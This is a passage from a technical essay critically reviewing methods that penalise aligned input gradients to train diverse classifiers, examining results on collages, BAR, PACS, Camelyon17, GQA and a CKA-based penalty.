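Activations can still leave a lot of room for trivial solutions, even when they have far fewer dimensions than the pixels. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 colour photograph from 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 activations. The cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so two random directions are usually close to orthogonal. Teney and colleagues estimated that the 1,024 activations they used for tissue images vary along only about 12 dimensions, which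 leaves roughly a thousand off-manifold directions. In their collage experiment, the extractor produced an 8 by 8 grid with 128 channels, or 8,192 activations, twice the number of pixels in a full-size collage.

The other hope is that activations are more meaningful than pixels, since a channel that responds to wheels is closer to a nameable property than a pixel is. But the penalty ignores whether individual channels have names, because rotating the axes of the feature space leaves all angles unchanged. Even when different features are at right angles in that space, the penalty can be zero for mixtures of them, as in the earlier example with four mixed tiles.

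The extractor must also encode the wanted feature. If its activations do not change with that feature, no classifier on top of them can use it, with or without the penalty.

An advantage of learned features is that they are often good enough for a linear classifier, whose gradient is its weight vector and is therefore the same at every input. If two linear classifiers have orthogonal gradients at the training examples, their gradients are orthogonal everywhere in the feature space. Training also takes less compute because the penalty no longer needs second derivatives.

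### Why the extractor has to stay frozen

In 2021, Teney and colleagues wrote their training objective as if the extractor and classifiers were trained together, but in their experiments the classifiers received either raw pixels or the output of a frozen ResNet. In 2022, they explained that training a shared extractor with the penalty would not work because the extractor could send the same feature to several channels. Classifiers reading different channels would then satisfy the penalty without becoming more diverse.

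A two-channel example shows this. Let f = h₁ and g = h₂, so that each classifier reads one channel. Their gradients with respect to the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), whatever the channels contain. Let z₁ be the digit in a collage and z₂ the house number, each coded as 1 or −1 and both equal to the label in training. The table compares three extractors. For the pixel column, assume that z₁ and z₂ depend on separate pixels and have pixel gradients of equal length.

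| Channels (h₁, h₂) | Squared cosine in feature space | Squared cosine in pixel space | Accuracy of g when only the house number predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z₁, z₂) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| (z₁, z₁) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| (z₁, z₁ + 0.1z₂) | 0 | 0.99 | 50% |

All three extractors allow perfect training accuracy and zero penalty, but only the first gives classifiers that use different features. Copying is also easier to learn, because the extractor needs to find only the simpler feature.

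This resembles the earlier example in which two inputs were always equal, except that training can now create the redundancy, which previously had to exist in the data. The third row shows that looking for exact duplicates would not be enough. More generally, training the extractor changes the coordinates in which the penalty measures angles, so the network can learn coordinates that make its classifiers orthogonal.

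Comparing gradients with respect to the pixels would reveal the copies, as the third column shows, but it would also bring back the solutions that rely on isolated pixels. Freezing the extractor is simpler and prevents training from creating new copies, though it does not remove any from pretraining.

### Redundancy in a frozen extractor

Experiments on frozen ResNet-50 activations suggest that pretraining leaves a lot of redundancy in them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers on these activations and looked for the few directions that determined the classifiers' decisions. One dataset was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background usually matches the type of bird.

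Three of the 2,048 dimensions were nearly enough to maintain accuracy. When the researchers kept an image's activations in those three dimensions and replaced the rest with another image's, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5%. When they replaced the three and kept the rest, it fell to 62.5%.

OrthoP, a method for training diverse models, removes the activation dimensions that the first classifier mainly depends on before training a second, instead of penalising gradients. The two classifiers then have nearly orthogonal gradients by construction, because each depends mainly on directions that the other ignores or never receives. Yet on Waterbirds their outputs had a correlation of 0.94 within each class, compared with 0.997 for ordinary retraining. The less accurate classifier repeated about 85% of the more accurate one's mistakes.

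The correlation may arise because the activations encode much the same information in several orthogonal directions. It could also have another cause, such as some photographs being clearer than others, which would help both a classifier that used the bird and one that used the background. Whatever the cause, nearly orthogonal gradients in this feature space did not produce very different outputs. The second classifiers were more distinct on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs, where the within-class correlation fell to 0.79.

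### Collages with ResNet features

Teney and colleagues repeated the collage experiment by passing the full-size collages through a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and training classifiers on activations from an intermediate layer. Classifiers trained on images in which only one tile was predictive reached 89.9% to 100% accuracy. The activations therefore contained enough information about every tile, so if the penalty failed to find one, a missing feature could not be the reason.

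The table shows the best accuracy on each test set, as Teney and colleagues reported it.

| Training | Models | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | not given | 99.8% | 49.9% | 50.7% | 49.9% | 62.6% |
| Penalty only | 4 | 86.8% | 60.2% | 62.1% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| Penalty only | 8 | 88.4% | 61.5% | 63.3% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| Penalty only | 24 | 93.9% | 58.2% | 57.7% | 52.1% | 65.5% |
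| With manifold constraint | 4 | 99.6% | 71.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% | 78.9% |
| With manifold constraint | 8 | 99.2% | 86.8% | 76.3% | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| With manifold constraint | 24 | 99.2% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 87.1% |
| Ceiling | | 100.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 95.1% |

Scores near 60% on 10,240 images are far above chance, so models with the penalty alone did use the house-number and clothing tiles. But a single model that mixes the features could produce nearly the same scores. Suppose a model recognises the tiles perfectly, gives the digit a weight of 2 and the house number and clothing a weight of 1 each, ignores the CIFAR-10 tile and breaks ties at random. It would score 87.5%, 62.5%, 62.5% and 50% on the four sets, which is very close to the results for eight models. The scores in the table may still come from different models, but they are poor evidence that the penalty separated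 the features.

With the manifold constraint, however, the models specialised. Each generally did well on one tile and not on the others, and accuracy kept improving as models were added, up to 24. As in the pixel experiment, the manifold came from unlabelled images that included the test collages, where the tiles vary independently.

On this benchmark, moving from pixels to learned features mainly raised what any classifier could achieve. The average for eight constrained models rose from 76.2% on pixels to 82.5% on ResNet features, but the ceiling also rose, from 85.5% to 95.1%, partly because the ResNet is a stronger network and partly because it received images with 16 times as many pixels. In both experiments, the constrained models closed about 60% of the gap between the unpenalised average and the ceiling. The dot-product penalty alone closed 7% of that gap on pixels and 11% on ResNet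 features.

These experiments also used the dot product instead of the squared cosine. Teney and colleagues write that "it works better but we don't know why". The results therefore provide little evidence about whether orthogonality in particular was useful.

The collages may also be easier than real photographs. The intermediate layer keeps its spatial layout, so most activations each belong to a single tile. In a photograph, features such as an object's shape and its texture would occupy the same positions in the grid and differ only in how they affect the channels.

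### Activity recognition

For the BAR photographs of activities, Teney and colleagues used a frozen ResNet-50 that averages each channel over the whole image. The penalty could therefore compare classifiers only by the channels they used, not by the parts of the image. With each gradient multiplied by the activations, as described earlier, the similarity of classifiers f and g was

Σ_c h_c² (∂f/∂h_c)(∂g/∂h_c),

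where c runs over the channels. They report that this worked clearly better than plain gradients on ResNet features.

Multiplying each gradient entry by its activation h_c removes channels that are inactive on an image from the comparison, since their h_c is zero. It also makes the result independent of the channels' units, because rescaling a channel to double its activation halves its gradient entry and leaves the product unchanged. The multiplication does not correct for channels that mix features or duplicate one another.

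The table gives the accuracy of collections of 64 classifiers on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds.

| Training | Average model | Ensemble | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on squared gradient length | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Penalty on squared logits | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Dot-product penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

Under the dot-product penalty, the best model improved by 2.2 points and the average model by 2.4, so the gap between them narrowed from 2.9 to 2.7 points. If the penalty had mainly spread the models over different features, we would expect that gap to widen. Instead, the whole collection improved, as it did under the two penalties that do not compare models.

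Teney and colleagues offer an explanation compatible with diversity. Ordinary training already finds the simplest solution, so any move away from it leads to more complex models, which happen to be better on BAR. They stress that this benefit is not general.

The ensemble results provide some support for diversity. Averaging predictions added 1.7 points to the typical model's accuracy with the dot-product penalty, compared with 1.1 without a penalty and 0.9 with the logit penalty. This suggests the models' errors overlapped less, though less overlap is not evidence of different features. The researchers chose the strength of every penalty on the test photographs, so the comparison between penalties is fair, but all the penalised accuracies may be somewhat optimistic.

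### Drawings, paintings and photographs

The PACS results are more favourable to the gradient comparison. Teney and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four visual styles, froze it, trained 64 classifiers on its activations and tested them on the remaining style. The table covers the tests on paintings. In the follow-up test on VLCS, the best model had to detect horses and people.

| Training | Average model on PACS | Best model on PACS | AUC of that model on VLCS |
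|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.5% | 85.7% | 74.6 |
| Squared gradient length | 85.1% | 85.8% | 74.1 |
| Absolute size of gradient entries | 84.7% | 86.1% | 76.3 |
| Squared logits | 84.5% | 85.2% | 74.6 |
| Dot-product penalty | 85.1% | 86.8% | 79.7 |
| Dot-product and logit penalties | 84.3% | 86.1% | 74.5 |

The improvement on PACS is about one point. In a second comparison in the same paper, the best model scored 85.1% without the penalty and 86.5% with it, so the baseline varies by half a point between experiments. Across all four styles, the best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2% with the penalty, and a randomly chosen model's rose from 82.0% to 82.9%.

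Shorter gradients are unlikely to have caused the five-point rise on VLCS, because none of the penalties on individual models came close to matching it. Accuracy on the test style also varied far more among the models in the penalised collection during training, with some worse than the baseline and some better. The penalty seems to have produced at least one model that works better on other kinds of images.

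The gain may be fragile, however. It disappeared when the researchers added the logit penalty, though the best model's accuracy on PACS remained above the baseline. They also didn't report how much the VLCS figures varied between runs. Nobody changed a nameable property of the pictures, such as texture or outlines, to find out what the better model used.

### Tumour images from new hospitals

On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues used frozen DenseNet-121 networks that the benchmark's creators had trained to detect tumours, and replaced only the final classifier. A linear classifier worked best, so they could also use the strict version of the manifold constraint.

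| Training | Best of 12 at the validation hospital | Best of 12 at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 85.3% | 74.6% |
| With soft constraint, VAE | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| With strict projection, VAE | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| With strict projection, PCA | 88.4% | 81.6% |

These gains are large and come from information that the original classifier had not used well. However, they depend on oracle selection, which helped the penalised collection because its 12 candidates were distinct. Retraining the baseline linear classifier from different starting weights gave nearly the same model each time, so the best of 12 was no better than a single model.

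The best of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the penalised classifiers had the same average accuracy as the baseline, a standard deviation of 3.8 points would therefore be enough to produce the 6.2-point gain reported for the penalty alone. Classifiers with randomly changed weights and the same training accuracy might vary as widely. Comparing the penalised classifiers with a set of these, or with a set trained with a penalty on gradient length, would show whether orthogonality adds anything beyond varied candidates. The reported ablations include neither comparison.

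Choosing the right model in practice also requires labels from the new hospital. The best model at the validation hospital was typically not the best at the test hospital, and accuracy at the training hospitals didn't predict accuracy at either one. But a small labelled sample was enough, because accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the rest. Training a linear classifier directly on a sample of that size would be another useful comparison.

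The strict PCA version used 12 principal components, the same as the number of models. Twelve orthogonal gradients together cover every direction the PCA retained, but an individual gradient may not match a feature. For any unit-length feature direction s, the squared cosines between s and the 12 gradients add up to 1. The penalty is zero whether one gradient aligns perfectly with s and the others are orthogonal to it, or all 12 have a cosine of 0.29 with s.

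### Dependence on the extractor

All the Camelyon17 results above use one pretrained network. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the ten networks that the benchmark's creators had trained. The table gives the accuracy at the test hospital without the penalty, and the change in percentage points for the best of 12 penalised models.

| Extractor | No penalty | Penalty alone | With strict projection, PCA |
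|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | +6.2 | +13.2 |
| 2 | 78.0% | +4.5 | +5.8 |
| 3 | 73.3% | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 4 | 60.4% | +4.4 | +12.2 |
| 5 | 78.3% | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 78.5% | +2.9 | +5.3 |
| 7 | 64.4% | +1.3 | +7.2 |
| 8 | 74.2% | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| 9 | 71.9% | +4.1 | +6.7 |
| 10 | 60.2% | +2.3 | +3.4 |

The main results come from the first extractor, which had the largest gain in both columns. On average, the penalty alone added 2.6 points and the penalty with projection added 6.0. With extractor 5, even the best penalised model was less accurate than the baseline, so the penalty must have lowered the accuracy of all 12 models.

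Without a penalty, extractors 4 and 10 were almost equally accurate, but projection added 12.2 points for extractor 4 and only 3.4 for extractor 10. Perhaps extractor 10 never learned the information that would help at the new hospital, or perhaps it encodes that information in a form the method did not find. Accuracy without a penalty already varied by 18 points across the ten extractors, more than the method added to any of them. Teney and colleagues suggest applying the method during pretraining to remove this dependence on the extractor. That would take much more computation and require a safeguard against duplicated channels.

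### Questions about images

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a photograph. For the GQA dataset, Teney and colleagues took 2,048 features from an object detector for each of 36 image regions and averaged them over the regions. They applied the penalty to the averaged features, so the models received no information about where anything was.

They then used Grad-CAM to estimate which regions each model relied on, and measured how similarly two models ranked the regions. The table shows results for collections of three models. "Unusual answers" is a test set of questions whose correct answers are rare for their question type. The experiment on all questions includes two pairs of penalised runs.

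| Questions | Training | Best accuracy, validation set | Best accuracy, unusual answers | Grad-CAM rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | No penalty | 67.9% | 66.5% | 0.68 |
| Yes/no | Penalty | 67.6% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Yes/no | Penalty and manifold constraint | 68.7% | 72.5% | 0.59 |
| All | No penalty | 49.7% | 35.6% | 0.14 |
| All | Penalty, first pair | 50.9% | 35.0% | 0.22 |
| All | Penalty and constraint, first pair | 51.0% | 35.2% | 0.19 |
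| All | Penalty, second pair | 50.7% | 34.0% | 0.16 |
| All | Penalty and constraint, second pair | 50.7% | 33.8% | 0.10 |

On yes/no questions, the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.57 under the penalty. Teney and colleagues consider it notable that models came to focus on different regions although the penalty compared only channels. But the two are closely linked. If v_k is the feature vector of region k, a model's Grad-CAM score for that region is ∇f·v_k. Across the regions of an image, the covariance between two models' scores is therefore

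∇fᵀC∇g,

where C is the covariance of the region features. If those features varied equally in all directions, orthogonal gradients would make this covariance zero automatically. A rank correlation of 0.57 shows that the models still ranked the regions in broadly similar ways.

Larger differences between the models' heatmaps also did not coincide with more accurate answers. Adding the manifold constraint raised accuracy on unusual answers from 67.1% to 72.5%, while the heatmaps became slightly more alike. In one of the paper's illustrations, three models have different heatmaps for a question about whether a man is wearing glasses, but all three wrongly answer yes.

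On the full set of questions, three of the four penalised runs had a higher correlation than the baseline. The two runs with the penalty alone had correlations of 0.22 and 0.16, so differences between runs or settings may be as large as the effect of the penalty. Accuracy on unusual answers fell slightly in all four penalised runs. The researchers had trained only three models at a time and said they were still exploring other settings.

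### Comparing representations without a pretrained extractor

More recently, researchers have tried to make networks learn different features from the start, so that the result does not depend on what a pretrained extractor encodes. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested a penalty on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that compares pairs of inputs instead of channels. Networks therefore cannot satisfy this penalty by storing the same feature in different channels.

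CKA can be high even when two networks use different features, if those features both predict the label. When each network's representation is a single number, the usual linear form of CKA equals the squared correlation between the two numbers. In the earlier example, z₁ and z₂ were each 2y plus independent noise and had a correlation of 0.8, so CKA would be 0.64 even though the networks used separate features. The penalty would push such networks to represent the label less clearly.

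In image classification, Yunis compared ensembles by training a linear classifier on their activations and testing it on OOD data. Ensembles trained with the CKA penalty did substantially better than ensembles whose networks differed only in their random starting weights. This shows that their activations contained more useful information, but it doesn't show that each network based its predictions on a different feature. In language modelling, Yunis tried many variations of the penalty, but none made an ensemble better at predicting OOD text than an ordinary one. Three methods that work on the models' outputs, including one that rewards different predictions, also made no significant difference there.
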